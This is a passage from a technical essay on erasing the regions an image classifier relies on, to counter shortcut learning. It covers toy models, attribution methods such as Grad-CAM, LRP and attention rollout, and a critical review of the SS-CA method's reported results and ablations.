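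Recomputing the mask as the classifier changes also weakens the result. At (0, 10), the core cue contributes everything, so a fresh attribution map would mark the core cue. A margin of 1 under either mask requires the weights (1, 10). With those weights, a flipped shortcut cancels the core cue and the score is exactly 0. To reach (0, 10), the engineer has to keep the mask on the shortcut, for example by computing it once from the ERM classifier and reusing it.

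Puli and colleagues show the same preference in a less artificial setting. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples. Each example had a core cue of size 1 that was always right, a shortcut of size 10 that was right 90% of the time, and 298 dimensions of random noise. The classifier fitted the training data perfectly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorised the noise in the exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when the shortcut is large enough and there is enough noise, even with fewer parameters than examples.

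Their remedy is a set of losses that push all examples towards the same margin, without needing a mask. They prove that, in their setting, a classifier with exactly equal margins uses only the core cue if there are more examples than dimensions. The remedy depends on exceptions, which have lower margins when a classifier relies on the shortcut. Model B has no exceptions and its margins are already equal, so the losses would change nothing there, whereas erasing would create exceptions.

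A test on real photographs suggests that neglected cues can be recoverable. *Gradient Starvation* reports results for a classifier that distinguishes blond from dark hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training pictures. With ERM, the classifier was right on 94.61% of all test pictures, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the subgroup it handled worst, was 40.35%. Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy to 83.24% and lowered average accuracy to 91.64%. The classifier could evidently learn from the hair itself, although the researchers tuned four settings to get this result.

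The paper also describes a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A network can fit the book by following the arrows and never learn to play. The authors see no harm in learning the arrows, only in failing to learn chess as well. The coloured digits illustrate the difference. When the researchers removed the digit and left only its misleading colour, both ERM and spectral decoupling scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. But ERM was completely certain of its answers and spectral decoupling was not, so under spectral decoupling the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were visible.

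Recent theoretical results agree that shortcuts have an early advantage but differ on what happens later. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, a linearised network learns a frequent and strong shortcut faster than the core cue. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network where the core cue is whether two inputs differ and the shortcut is a simpler linear feature. In this setting, the shortcut eventually suppresses the core cue, and it is certain to dominate when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

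Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, give a more hopeful result for ordinary training. In their analysis, computing each step from the full dataset favours the shortcut, while using small random batches favours the core cue. Their network for coloured digits learned colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. The proof assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two cues, which may not hold when the core cue is hard to learn. Still, an engineer who examines a classifier early in training could wrongly conclude that it neglects a cue it would come to rely on later. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that the highest-ranked components of networks trained on the digit-and-vehicle images generally did respond to the vehicle. In such cases the erased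 examples may only need to increase the influence of a feature that the network already has.

### How much evidence is left

In Model C, the erased cue was the only evidence. Every erased input looks the same, so the classifier has to give the label +1 the same probability p for all of them. If the two labels are equally common, the average loss is −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p), which has its minimum of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 at p = ½. Training cannot reduce the loss further unless the classifier memorises individual examples from whatever irrelevant detail remains.

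Erasing one cue can also leave the remaining cue uninformative. Suppose the label is +1 when two cues agree and −1 when they differ, and each combination is equally common. With one cue erased, the other predicts the label no better than chance, so the loss is again at least 0.693. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021) show in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* that if each input is set to zero with probability p, the part of the average label that depends on the product of k inputs shrinks by a factor of (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.5, the effect of a single input falls to a half and that of a four-input product to a sixteenth.

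Lengerich and colleagues tested how the best dropout rate changes with the number of features that must act together. They added a class to a collection of newsgroup posts, and a post belonged to it when k added features all exceeded a threshold. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for one feature to 0.25 for two and 0.125 for three. On bicycle hire records, where the effect of the hour depends on the day, the best rate was zero.

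Photographs usually contain far more redundant evidence than these examples. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which replaces a fraction of the pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. On ImageNet, a standard dataset of over a million labelled photographs, a network trained and tested on intact images was right 76.68% of the time. A network retrained with 90% of the pixels replaced at random was still right 63.53% of the time.

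That figure is encouraging, but it probably overstates how much evidence would survive a targeted mask. The remaining tenth of the pixels is scattered over the whole object and still gives a coarse picture of it, whereas one solid hole may remove a cow's entire head. The test images also came from the same source as the training images, so some of the surviving evidence may be shortcuts.

The engineer can tell the first three models apart by training a new classifier only on erased inputs and comparing its loss on such inputs with the ERM classifier's. Both losses are measured on held-out examples so that memorisation does not count. The table shows Model B at the point in training where ERM gives the correct label a probability of 0.98.

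| Setting | ERM on intact inputs | ERM on erased inputs | New classifier on erased inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.67 | close to 0 |
| Model C | close to 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

All three models show a reliance gap, but only Model B's new classifier does better than ERM on the erased inputs. The difference between the last two columns is the part of the erased loss that training could remove.

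With a deep network, the unfamiliar fill also raises the values in the ERM column, sometimes by a lot. Without retraining, the original ImageNet network was right only 0.5% of the time on images with 90% of their pixels replaced. An engineer can reduce this effect by first training the ERM classifier briefly on images with randomly placed holes of the same size. If it then does nearly as well on the targeted holes as the new classifier, its earlier errors came from unfamiliarity with holes rather than from neglecting a cue.

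### What theory proves about removing evidence

*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the theorem closest to complement-mask augmentation. In its setting, each class has two features, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft, and either is enough to identify it. Most images show both features clearly, and a few show only one. With ordinary training, a three-layer network learns only one feature per class, which one depends on its random starting weights, and it gets about half of the single-feature images wrong. If the augmentation sometimes weakens one feature and leaves the other intact, the network learns both and classifies nearly all images correctly.

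The proof assumes two things an engineer would need to establish: that both features are genuine and that one of them survives each erasure. If one feature were grass, the result would suggest that the network learns the cow as well. That would help with a cow on a beach, but it would not settle what the network predicts for a camel on grass, where the two features point to different classes. The experiments don't test this either. Erasing random squares raised accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), from 63.69% to 66.86% for one network and from 73.75% to 77.60% for another.

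*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) finds a different reason for erasing to work. In each of its images, one patch contains a feature that identifies the class, another contains strong random noise, and the rest contain weak noise. Some features are common, some rare and some extremely rare. A two-layer network memorises strong noise more slowly than it learns common features, but faster than it learns rare ones. Once it has fitted an image by memorising the noise, the gradient fades and the network never learns the rare feature.

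Cutout sometimes removes the strong noise, which lets the network learn the rare features. The network still doesn't learn the extremely rare features, because it memorises even weak noise faster than it learns them, and there are too many patches of weak noise to erase. CutMix pastes a region of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. When its loss is minimised, every patch contributes equally to the output, so the network learns all the features, though it also memorises the noise. For example, if 80% of images have common features, 15% rare ones and 5% extremely rare ones, the theorems' formulas give test accuracies of 90% for ERM, 97.5% for Cutout and nearly 100% for CutMix.

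The noise in this setting does not predict the label, so it isn't a shortcut, and conditions are the same in training and testing. The theorems therefore support erasing as a remedy for memorisation. Oh and Yun suggest that removing noise more precisely could work better than cutting random patches. An attribution mask would do this on images with rare features, where the classifier relies on memorised noise. But on images with common features, it would erase the only patch with any evidence, leaving the classifier in the same position as Model C. Cutout, which removes two of the eight patches at random, erases that patch only a quarter of the time.

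A third result comes from training without labels. *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling* (Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses networks that reconstruct their own input. A network given the whole input gains most by copying the measurements that vary most, even if the variation is noise. When it has to predict hidden measurements from visible ones, only correlations between them help. For a linear version with uneven noise, the paper proves that hiding inputs lets the network find a shared signal that it otherwise misses. This supports the general idea that hiding inputs changes what is useful for a network to learn. But grass and cows are correlated too, so the result gives no reason to expect that hiding inputs favours the core cue.

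### Whether the mask can find the shortcut

If we reverse the sizes in Model B, so that the core cue has size 1 and the shortcut 0.1, ERM puts a weight of 0.990 on the core cue and 0.099 on the shortcut. The classifier is already sound, scoring +0.98 when the shortcut flips. The attribution map marks the core cue because it contributes most. Training on the erased examples then gives the core cue a weight of 0 and the shortcut a weight of 10, and the score when the shortcut flips is −1.

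The training data in the two versions differ only in the names of the cues, so the engineer cannot determine from those data which version applies. The comparison with a new classifier gives the same figures for both. The engineer needs information from outside the training data, for instance from a person who looks at a sample of masks, or from test pictures of cows away from grass.

A map also may not mark what the classifier used. Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR to test this. If a map is good, erasing the pixels it ranks highest should reduce a retrained network's accuracy more than erasing random pixels. Three common methods failed this test on all three image collections and at every fraction of pixels removed: plain gradients, integrated gradients (which average the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients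 on the way back through the network). SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, did much better than random and appeared to remove whole objects.

These results are less damaging for complement-mask augmentation than they seem. ROAR measures how much information about the label is lost when the marked pixels are removed. If a map marked only the grass, the cow would remain visible and a retrained network would lose little accuracy. The map would score poorly even though it is the one the engineer needs. Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant evidence can hide the effect of a removal. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that a map's blurriness persistently biases its score. A map that does well in ROAR may even be a worse choice for erasing, since removing whole objects would erase the cow and leave the grass.

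### When reliance moves to another shortcut

Model D has three cues that are always right in training, with sizes 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The first two are shortcuts, such as grass and a fence, and the third is the core cue. ERM gives them weights of 0.794, 0.397 and 0.079. If the mask covers only the grass, the smallest weights that give a margin of 1 on both intact and erased examples are 0, 1.923 and 0.385. The model then relies mostly on the fence. The table gives the scores for a positive example when one or both shortcuts flip.

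| What flips | ERM | After erasing the first cue |
|---|---|---|
| Grass only | −0.59 | +1.00 |
| Fence only | +0.60 | −0.92 |
| Both | −0.98 | −0.92 |

Erasing the grass corrects the prediction when only the grass is misleading, but makes a correct prediction wrong when only the fence is misleading. Researchers later saw this pattern in experiments and named it after the fairground game Whac-A-Mole. Erasing both shortcuts together would put a weight of 10 on the core cue and none on either shortcut, but the engineer would first have to find the second shortcut.

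Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove a related result for linear regression. In one of their examples, a model has two shortcuts, each with a weight of 2/3, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1. They also trained a network to detect lipstick in CelebA portraits, with hair colour and whether the person wears earrings as extra inputs. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy under the less favourable earring value from 68.5% to 66.7%. For people with earrings and no lipstick, the group on which the network was already least accurate, accuracy fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. These changes are small but in the direction the theory predicts.

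### Whether the shortcut will fail in use

Even a mask that finds the shortcut can reduce accuracy. In Khani and Liang's simplest example, the correct output is twice the first core feature plus twice the second, but in the only training example the first feature is 1 and the second is 0. The shortcut equals the first feature plus α times the second. Without the shortcut, the smallest weights that fit the example are 2 on the first feature and 0 on the second. With the shortcut, a weight of 1 on the first feature and 1 on the shortcut fits equally well and has a smaller norm. Since the shortcut contains α times the second feature, this model effectively gives that feature a weight of α rather than 0.

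If α is 1.5, the model with the shortcut is off by 0.5 on the second feature, and the model without it is off by 2. If α is −1, the model with the shortcut has the larger error, 3. Whether removing the shortcut helps therefore depends on a feature that never varied in training. Khani and Liang prove that balancing the data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the target does not guarantee that removing it will help.

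Complement-mask augmentation keeps the intact examples, but this offers no protection here. A linear model that fits both versions of an example exactly must make the same prediction with and without the shortcut, so the shortcut's weight must be zero, as if the engineer had removed the shortcut.

Erasing an input can improve accuracy on some cases and reduce it on others. When Khani and Liang removed the earring input, average accuracy on the lipstick task fell from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings and no lipstick, but fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both. They had only 1,000 labelled portraits for training, and in a similar experiment with digits, the overall drop in accuracy shrank as the training set grew. They also recovered most of the lost average accuracy, reaching 83.2%, by having the original network label 50,000 more portraits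 and adding these to the training data for the network without the earring input.

An engineer can use such figures to calculate when removing a shortcut raises accuracy. In Model A, the core cue alone gives 85% accuracy, so relying on it is more accurate than following the shortcut only if the shortcut is right less than 85% of the time in use. Khani and Liang's digit experiment allows a similar calculation. A network had to name the left digit of a pair and was also given the label of the right digit, which matched in 90% of cases. Removing that label reduced accuracy on matching pairs by 1.8 points, from 96.6% to 94.8%, and raised it on mismatched pairs by 10.7 points, from 53.4% to 64.1%. Removal therefore raises overall accuracy only if mismatched pairs make up more than about 14% of the cases in use.

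## Choosing the regions to erase

The mask has to cover what the classifier relies on, whether or not that is part of the labelled object. Many comparisons of attribution methods instead measure whether the map falls on the labelled object. A map that marks the grass behind a cow fails that test, even if the classifier used only the grass. An engineer needs a faithful map, in which the regions with the highest scores should be the ones whose removal changes the output most.

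### Grad-CAM and its variants

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient, which can cancel out evidence. Suppose a feature map has an activation of 2 on both the grass and the cow, and the gradient of the "cow" score is +1 on the grass and −1 on the cow. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives this feature map no weight. HiResCAM, one of the variants that *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes, instead multiplies activation by gradient at each position, so it gives the grass a score of +2. The two methods agree for networks such as ResNets, which average each feature map and pass the averages to one linear layer, because the gradient is the same at every position.

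Both methods take one forward and one backward pass. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) reviews further variants, including Integrated Grad-CAM, which changes how gradients are converted to scores, and LIFT-CAM, which changes how feature maps are weighted. It does not identify a best variant overall, and it notes that the original papers do not all use the same benchmark. Most variants are as coarse as Grad-CAM, so a cell 32 pixels wide can contain both a hoof and the grass around it.

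Computing the map for a vision transformer requires extra decisions. The network cuts the picture into patches, turns each into a vector called a token, and usually adds a class token from which it reads the label. In this design the final patch tokens receive no gradient, so a map computed there would be empty and has to be taken from an earlier point in the network. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or related methods to such networks and found that most do not fully explain how they adapted the method.

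*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives some of the results. The "peak" columns show how often the highest point of the attribution map fell inside a box around the object. A random point falls inside the box 61% of the time. The "instability" columns show how much the map changes after a small change to the picture.

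| Method | Peak, ResNet-50 | Peak, ViT-B/16 | Peak, EfficientViT-B2 | Instability, ResNet-50 | Instability, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 1.94 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 17.18 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – | 0.09 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | – | 0.93 |

The instability columns matter more for erasing, because an unstable map moves the mask even when the classifier has not changed, which adds noise to training. Grad-CAM's instability is about seven times higher on the standard transformer, ViT-B/16, than on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM++, which weights gradients separately at each position, is far less stable than Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, although a few extreme pictures inflate its average instability. The rankings of methods on different networks had an average correlation of only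 0.35, so an engineer who changes architecture should check the attribution method again.

### Relevance propagation and attention weights

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit's value of 3 consists of 2 from grass and 1 from a leg, the grass receives two thirds of the unit's score. LRP takes about as much compute as an ordinary backward pass. It becomes unstable when large contributions cancel. If +10 from grass and −9 from sky add up to 1, their shares are 10 and −9 times the unit's score, and a slight change in either contribution changes the map a lot. Implementations usually limit this by adding a small constant to the sum they divide by.

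LRP also needs a suitable rule for every kind of layer. AttnLRP, a version for transformers, splits the relevance score equally between the attention weights and the values they multiply. It treats the softmax, which turns raw attention scores into weights, as locally linear. Its published rules covered only one of the seven transformers that Nishankar and colleagues tested.

Attention weights are cheaper, since they come from the forward pass alone. One common map shows the last layer's weights from the class token to each patch. Attention rollout combines all the layers through

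R_l = ½(A_l + I) R_(l−1),

where A_l is the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over its heads, and I is the identity matrix, which represents what each token carries forward unchanged. The calculation starts from R_0 = I, and the class token's row of the final matrix is the map.

Neither map depends on the class, so "cow" and "horse" get the same one. Both also ignore the content that each patch passes on. Suppose the class token gives a weight of 0.6 to a patch of sky whose content adds nothing to the "cow" score, and 0.1 to the cow's head, whose content would add 5 at full weight. The sky contributes 0 and the head contributes 0.5, but an attention map ranks the sky first. A map can be wrong in the same place every time, so rollout's stability in the table is weak evidence that it finds the right regions.

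*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) measured faithfulness by blanking an image's 196 patches one at a time, first from most to least important and then in reverse. A faithful ranking produces a large difference between the areas under the two curves. On ImageNet, the difference was 0.27 for rollout, 0.34 for LRP, 0.37 for AGCAM, which combines attention with gradients, and 0.38 for BiCAM, the paper's own method. In a two-class test on another photo dataset, rollout scored 0.15 and the other three scored between 0.40 and 0.46. Adding gradients to attention therefore seems worth the extra backward pass for a transformer.

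### Learning the mask during training

A network can also learn where to look while it learns to classify. Tan, Yu and Yang (2026), in *PatchGen*, add a module that compares every patch with every other patch and gives patch p the score

m_p = sigmoid(average of s_(p→q) over all patches q and attention heads),

where s_(p→q) is the raw attention score before the softmax and the sigmoid function turns the average into a number between 0 and 1. The classifier receives patch features multiplied by these scores. Additional losses push scores below 0.25 towards zero, reward confidence in the correct label, and make the features of pictures in the same class more alike. The mask has no fixed size.

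PatchGen keeps the high-scoring patches, so using it for complement-mask augmentation would require setting M to 1 on those patches to erase them instead. Tan and colleagues tested the scores in a similar way. Accuracy fell sharply when they replaced the patches that scored at least 0.5 but only slightly when they replaced the others, so the scores reflect what the classifier uses.

The module added about 4% to the trainable parameters and 8% to the time per epoch, compared with tuning only a linear classifier and the network's normalisation layers. With one mid-sized transformer, average accuracy rose from 76.0% to 76.9% on five datasets where the test pictures came from a new source. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 65.8% on wildlife-camera pictures, but fell from 86.1% to 83.7% on pictures of household and office objects.

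The losses reward marking any patch that predicts the label in the training data, even a patch of grass. PatchGen's theory assumes that each picture has a set of patches sufficient to predict the label in every setting, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the learned mask is not guaranteed to find it. Marking grass is a serious error for PatchGen, which keeps the marked patches, but not for a method that erases them.

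### When the marked place is not the source

Grad-CAM, attention maps and PatchGen all score positions inside the network, on the assumption that the features at each position describe the corresponding part of the picture. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on birds and faces. They divided each object into parts and trained linear classifiers to predict attributes, such as the colour of a bird's beak, from the features of one part. If features were local, the beak's features would predict the beak's colour much better than the wing's features would.

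The researchers compared two ways of isolating a part. In late masking, the network processes the whole picture, and the researchers then average the features at the part's position. In early masking, the network can use only that part's patches from the start. For DINOv2 on faces, the right part's mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded that of the wrong parts by 0.018 with late masking and 0.265 with early masking. This suggests that, after the network had processed the whole picture, the features at each position contained information about the whole face. On birds, the differences were 0.032 and 0.062. The smaller increase probably reflects real correlations, since a bird's head and wings often have similar colours.

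The same problem appeared in chest X-rays. For a network trained on them, the part that best predicted a finding overlapped the radiologists' markings 53% of the time with late masking and 62% with early masking. Aniraj and colleagues also built a two-stage network, which finds the parts first and then processes each one separately. Its overlap rate was 76%, compared with 58% for a single-stage version, but it needed about twice as much computation.

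Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, traced where a cue's influence goes. They used pictures with known shortcuts, including Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. They ran each picture through a network twice, once intact and once with the cue removed. At one layer at a time, they then replaced the intact run's features at the cue's position with those from the other run, and measured

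W = (intact score − score after replacement) / (intact score − score without the cue).

Suppose the score is 8 with the background and 3 without it. A replacement that lowers the score to 4 gives W = 0.8, and one that lowers it only to 7.5 gives W = 0.1. In 86% to 93% of cases, W eventually fell and stayed low. The median point where this happened was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. After W fell, changing the features at the cue's original position no longer undid most of the cue's effect.

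Grad-CAM usually reads the last convolutional layer, where the influence of the grass may already have moved to positions over the cow. The map could then mark the cow, and the engineer would erase the core cue and leave the shortcut in place. This is also a reason to erase pixels instead of late features. Erasing the right pixels removes a cue before it spreads, whereas setting late features to zero may leave its influence elsewhere. A map from an earlier layer is closer to the input and usually finer, but it tends to mark edges and textures that have little to do with the class. An engineer can compare several layers on a sample of pictures by erasing the pixels each map marks and measuring the fall in the score.

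### Which class to explain

A map explains the score of one class, and during training the engineer can choose either the predicted class or the true label. These are the same when the prediction is right. Suppose instead that a classifier that separates cows from camels is given a photograph of a camel on grass. The grass adds 2.0 to the lead of "cow" over "camel" and the hump subtracts 0.5, so the classifier wrongly predicts "cow".

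Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a camel on grass as "cow". The map for the predicted class marks the grass. With the grass erased, the network gives "camel" a probability of 0.62, and training strengthens its response to the hump. The map for the true label marks the hump. Erasing the hump leaves only grass, so the probability of "camel" is 0.12, and training weakens the link between grass and cows. That may help against the shortcut, but nothing left in the photograph identifies a camel, so a flexible network may memorise the image.

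For misclassified examples, which are most common early in training, it is safer to base the mask on the predicted class rather than the true class. The mask then also depends only on the photograph, so the shape of the erased region cannot leak the true label.

Another option is to explain the difference between the true class's score and a particular rival class's score, which also picks out regions that mainly lower the rival's score.

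### Searching over sets of regions

The most direct test of whether a region matters is to erase it and run the network again. RISE does this with thousands of random masks, then averages them, weighting each by the score the network gives to the visible part of the image. This works with any architecture, but the average can hide regions that matter only in combination.

*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds a set one region at a time with a method called LIMA. The objective mainly rewards sets that reproduce the network's internal representation of the picture when shown alone, and gives a smaller reward to sets whose removal disrupts it. Minor terms favour confident predictions and varied regions. Ordinary greedy search takes 1,225 evaluations to rank 49 regions. LIMA takes 805 because it picks both an important and an unimportant region in each round. Most evaluations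 require two passes through the network, so one picture can take about 1,600 passes, compared with two for Grad-CAM.

An earlier version, *Less is More* (2024), treated the objective as submodular, meaning that a region adds less when the set already contains more regions. If such an objective also never decreases as the set grows, greedy search guarantees a certain quality of result. The 2025 version drops the assumption of submodularity, because two regions can matter more together than separately. LIMA can therefore still miss redundant cues, such as grass on both sides of a cow. Its results also depend on how the engineer divides the picture and how the network responds to unfamiliar pictures with most regions missing.

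### SS-CA from search to training

Subset-Selected Counterfactual Augmentation (SS-CA) turns LIMA into a training method. Chen and colleagues published it in November 2025 in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* and later revised it. The method is called "counterfactual" because it searches for the regions that would have to be removed for the network to prefer another class.

For each picture it searches, SS-CA picks a rival at random from the highest-scoring wrong classes. It then adds regions to a set S, each time choosing the one that most increases

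F(S) = a·p_rival(without S) + b·[1 − p_true(without S)] + a·[1 − p_rival(S alone)] + b·p_true(S alone),

where p_rival and p_true are the network's probabilities for the two classes. The first two terms reward regions whose removal favours the rival, and the last two reward regions that support the true class by themselves. The best results came with a four times as large as b.

Suppose an image shows a cow on grass, the rival class is "horse", a = 4 and b = 1. If the network gives "horse" 0.30 and "cow" 0.40 without the grass, and "horse" 0.05 and "cow" 0.80 for the grass alone, then F = 1.2 + 0.6 + 3.8 + 0.8 = 6.4. If it gives "horse" 0.05 and "cow" 0.90 without the legs, and "horse" 0.40 and "cow" 0.30 for the legs alone, then F = 0.2 + 0.1 + 2.4 + 0.3 = 3.0. The search selects the grass because its F is higher. It stops when the prediction changes or after a set number of rounds, and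 a limit of 20 worked best.

The picture must then pass a gate before it enters training. Filling in the selected regions must reduce the margin (the true class's score before the softmax minus the highest score of any other class), and the network must still predict the true class. The fill is a mixture of a low-frequency version of the picture (50%), a blurred version (25%) and the mean colour (25%). It removes less than the zeros that SS-CA uses during the search. If the search ended because the prediction changed, the picture can pass the gate only if the network predicts the true class again with the milder fill.

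Accepted pictures keep their original labels and enter the joint loss with an erasure weight λ of 0.03, so they account for less than 3% of the total weight in any batch.

Chen and colleagues tested three networks. They fine-tuned all the weights of ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16. For CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, they trained only a linear classifier on top of the fixed image encoder. The test sets were ordinary held-out pictures, artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and sketches. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent with ordinary training, then with SS-CA.

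| Training data | Network | Ordinary test | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | CLIP | 89.50 → 92.74 | 60.94 → 67.97 | 57.56 → 61.86 |
| ImageNet-100 | ViT-B/16 | 93.45 → 94.86 | 53.15 → 55.46 | 47.81 → 50.65 |
| ImageNet-100 | ResNet-101 | 91.33 → 93.02 | 50.13 → 54.19 | 45.76 → 46.45 |
| TinyImageNet | CLIP | 73.31 → 76.53 | 46.43 → 48.32 | 54.99 → 55.47 |
| TinyImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 86.68 → 89.54 | 24.40 → 26.25 | 30.90 → 31.21 |
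| TinyImageNet | ResNet-101 | 75.67 → 80.27 | 11.29 → 20.81 | 11.34 → 22.67 |
| ImageNet-1k | CLIP | 71.44 → 77.14 | 31.63 → 49.67 | 33.94 → 38.02 |
| ImageNet-1k | ViT-B/16 | 79.01 → 81.49 | 37.05 → 40.76 | 25.07 → 26.74 |
| ImageNet-1k | ResNet-101 | 79.01 → 78.93 | 36.79 → 38.42 | 25.72 → 26.78 |

SS-CA raised accuracy in 26 of the 27 comparisons. Two earlier methods that choose regions with class activation maps kept accuracy within 0.7 points of ordinary training throughout. The researchers also tested the ImageNet-100 CLIP classifier on pictures that were noisy, blurred, brightened, flipped or altered in contrast. SS-CA raised accuracy on these by 2.0 to 4.0 points, about as much as the 3.2 points it gained on unaltered pictures. It therefore improved the classifier overall but didn't make it much less sensitive to these changes.

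Training with SS-CA took 1.54 times as long as ordinary training and used 1.37 times as much memory. Training with Grad-CAM took 1.25 times as long and used 1.63 times as much memory, while training with LIMA took 1.79 times as long and used 1.42 times as much. SS-CA needs less time and memory than LIMA because it searches only at selected intervals and limits the number of erased pictures in each batch.

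With 49 regions, a search of 20 rounds takes 790 evaluations, or 1,580 forward passes. An ordinary training step takes about as long as three forward passes per picture, so 54% more time allows about 1.6 extra passes per picture. By this rough calculation, SS-CA could run a full search on only about one picture in a thousand, though searches that stop early take fewer passes.

### What the ablation can separate

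An ablation changes one component of a method at a time to see which ones matter. The SS-CA ablation used only CLIP. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of the ablation's nine tests.

| Regions erased | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-1k | Renditions, after ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.50 | 71.44 | 31.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.04 | 71.57 | 31.72 |
| LIMA | 90.41 | 71.78 | 32.03 |
| Counterfactual Grad-CAM | 89.14 | 71.80 | 32.18 |
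| Counterfactual search | 91.14 | 72.35 | 34.77 |
| Counterfactual search with the full fill | 92.74 | 77.14 | 49.67 |

Using a rival class to choose regions did not consistently help Grad-CAM, but it did improve the search. On ImageNet-100, choosing regions by counterfactual search added 1.6 points, and the full fill added another 1.6. On renditions, after training on ImageNet-1k, the choice of regions added about 3 points and the fill about 15, so the largest gain in the paper comes mainly from what SS-CA uses to fill the erased regions.

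The ablation doesn't test the full fill on Grad-CAM regions or on random ones. Without the random control, we can't tell whether the fill needs carefully chosen regions. Blurring parts of a picture weakens fine texture, and renditions often have unusual textures, so the same fill in random places might produce much of the gain.

The CLIP baseline may also have been weak. The learning rate was one millionth, and 30 epochs of ImageNet-100 amount to about 30,000 steps. The optimiser, AdamW, typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so each weight in the linear classifier could move by only about 0.03 in total. If training had not converged, the comparison may partly reflect which method learns faster. Because the encoder was fixed, any gain for CLIP came from using existing features differently.

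None of the benchmarks contains a planted shortcut. Renditions and sketches change the style but do not remove or reverse a cue that the researchers know the network relies on. The paper's example is a swan that a network recognises by its head alone and should also recognise by its neck or wings. The head, neck and wings are all core cues, so the results are better evidence that the network learns more parts of an object than that it stops depending on the background.

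The gate makes SS-CA less suitable for that second purpose. If a network relies entirely on grass, filling in the grass will often change its prediction, and the gate then discards the picture. In a two-class problem, every picture the gate accepts has a loss below 0.69, so the strongest examples of dependence are never used in training. The gate does protect against erasing the whole cow, but it cannot distinguish a picture with no evidence left from one with evidence the network has not learned to use. A classifier trained only on erased pictures, as in the earlier test for neglected cues, could tell them apart.

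## Choosing how much to erase and what to put there

An attribution map only ranks the regions of a photograph. The engineer still has to decide how far down the ranking to erase, whether to erase single pixels or whole blocks, how often to erase, and what to put in the erased area.

### Where to cut off the map

The cow example erased a fixed share of the map, the top fifth, which came to ten cells or 10,240 of the photograph's 50,176 pixels. The alternative is to erase everything above a threshold, such as half the map's highest score. Perhaps two cells pass the threshold if the network relies on a single hoof, and perhaps twenty if it relies on a wide strip of grass. Always erasing ten cells would remove eight too many in the first case and leave half the grass in the second. A threshold, which *MaskTune* also uses, adapts to the size of the cue. It works badly on a nearly flat map, where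 most of the photograph can score above half the maximum, so it needs an upper limit on the erased area.

In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured how much various thresholds erase from ImageNet pictures. They used a segmentation network to estimate each object's outline.

| Threshold | Share of the picture erased | Share of the object erased |
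|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 48% |
| 0.3 | 39% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 80% |

Lowering the threshold makes the mask less selective. At 0.7, the share of the object erased is nearly three times the share of the whole picture erased, and at 0.2 it is only about one and a half times. Xiao and colleagues wanted to cover the object, so this bias towards it suited them, but an engineer who hopes to erase a shortcut in the background may find that the map falls mostly on the object.

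How much of a picture to erase depends on the dataset, because what remains has to be enough to determine the label. An engineer can find an upper limit by repeating the test for neglected cues, erasing a larger share each time, until the new classifier's accuracy on held-out erased pictures starts to drop sharply.

### Pixels or blocks, always or sometimes

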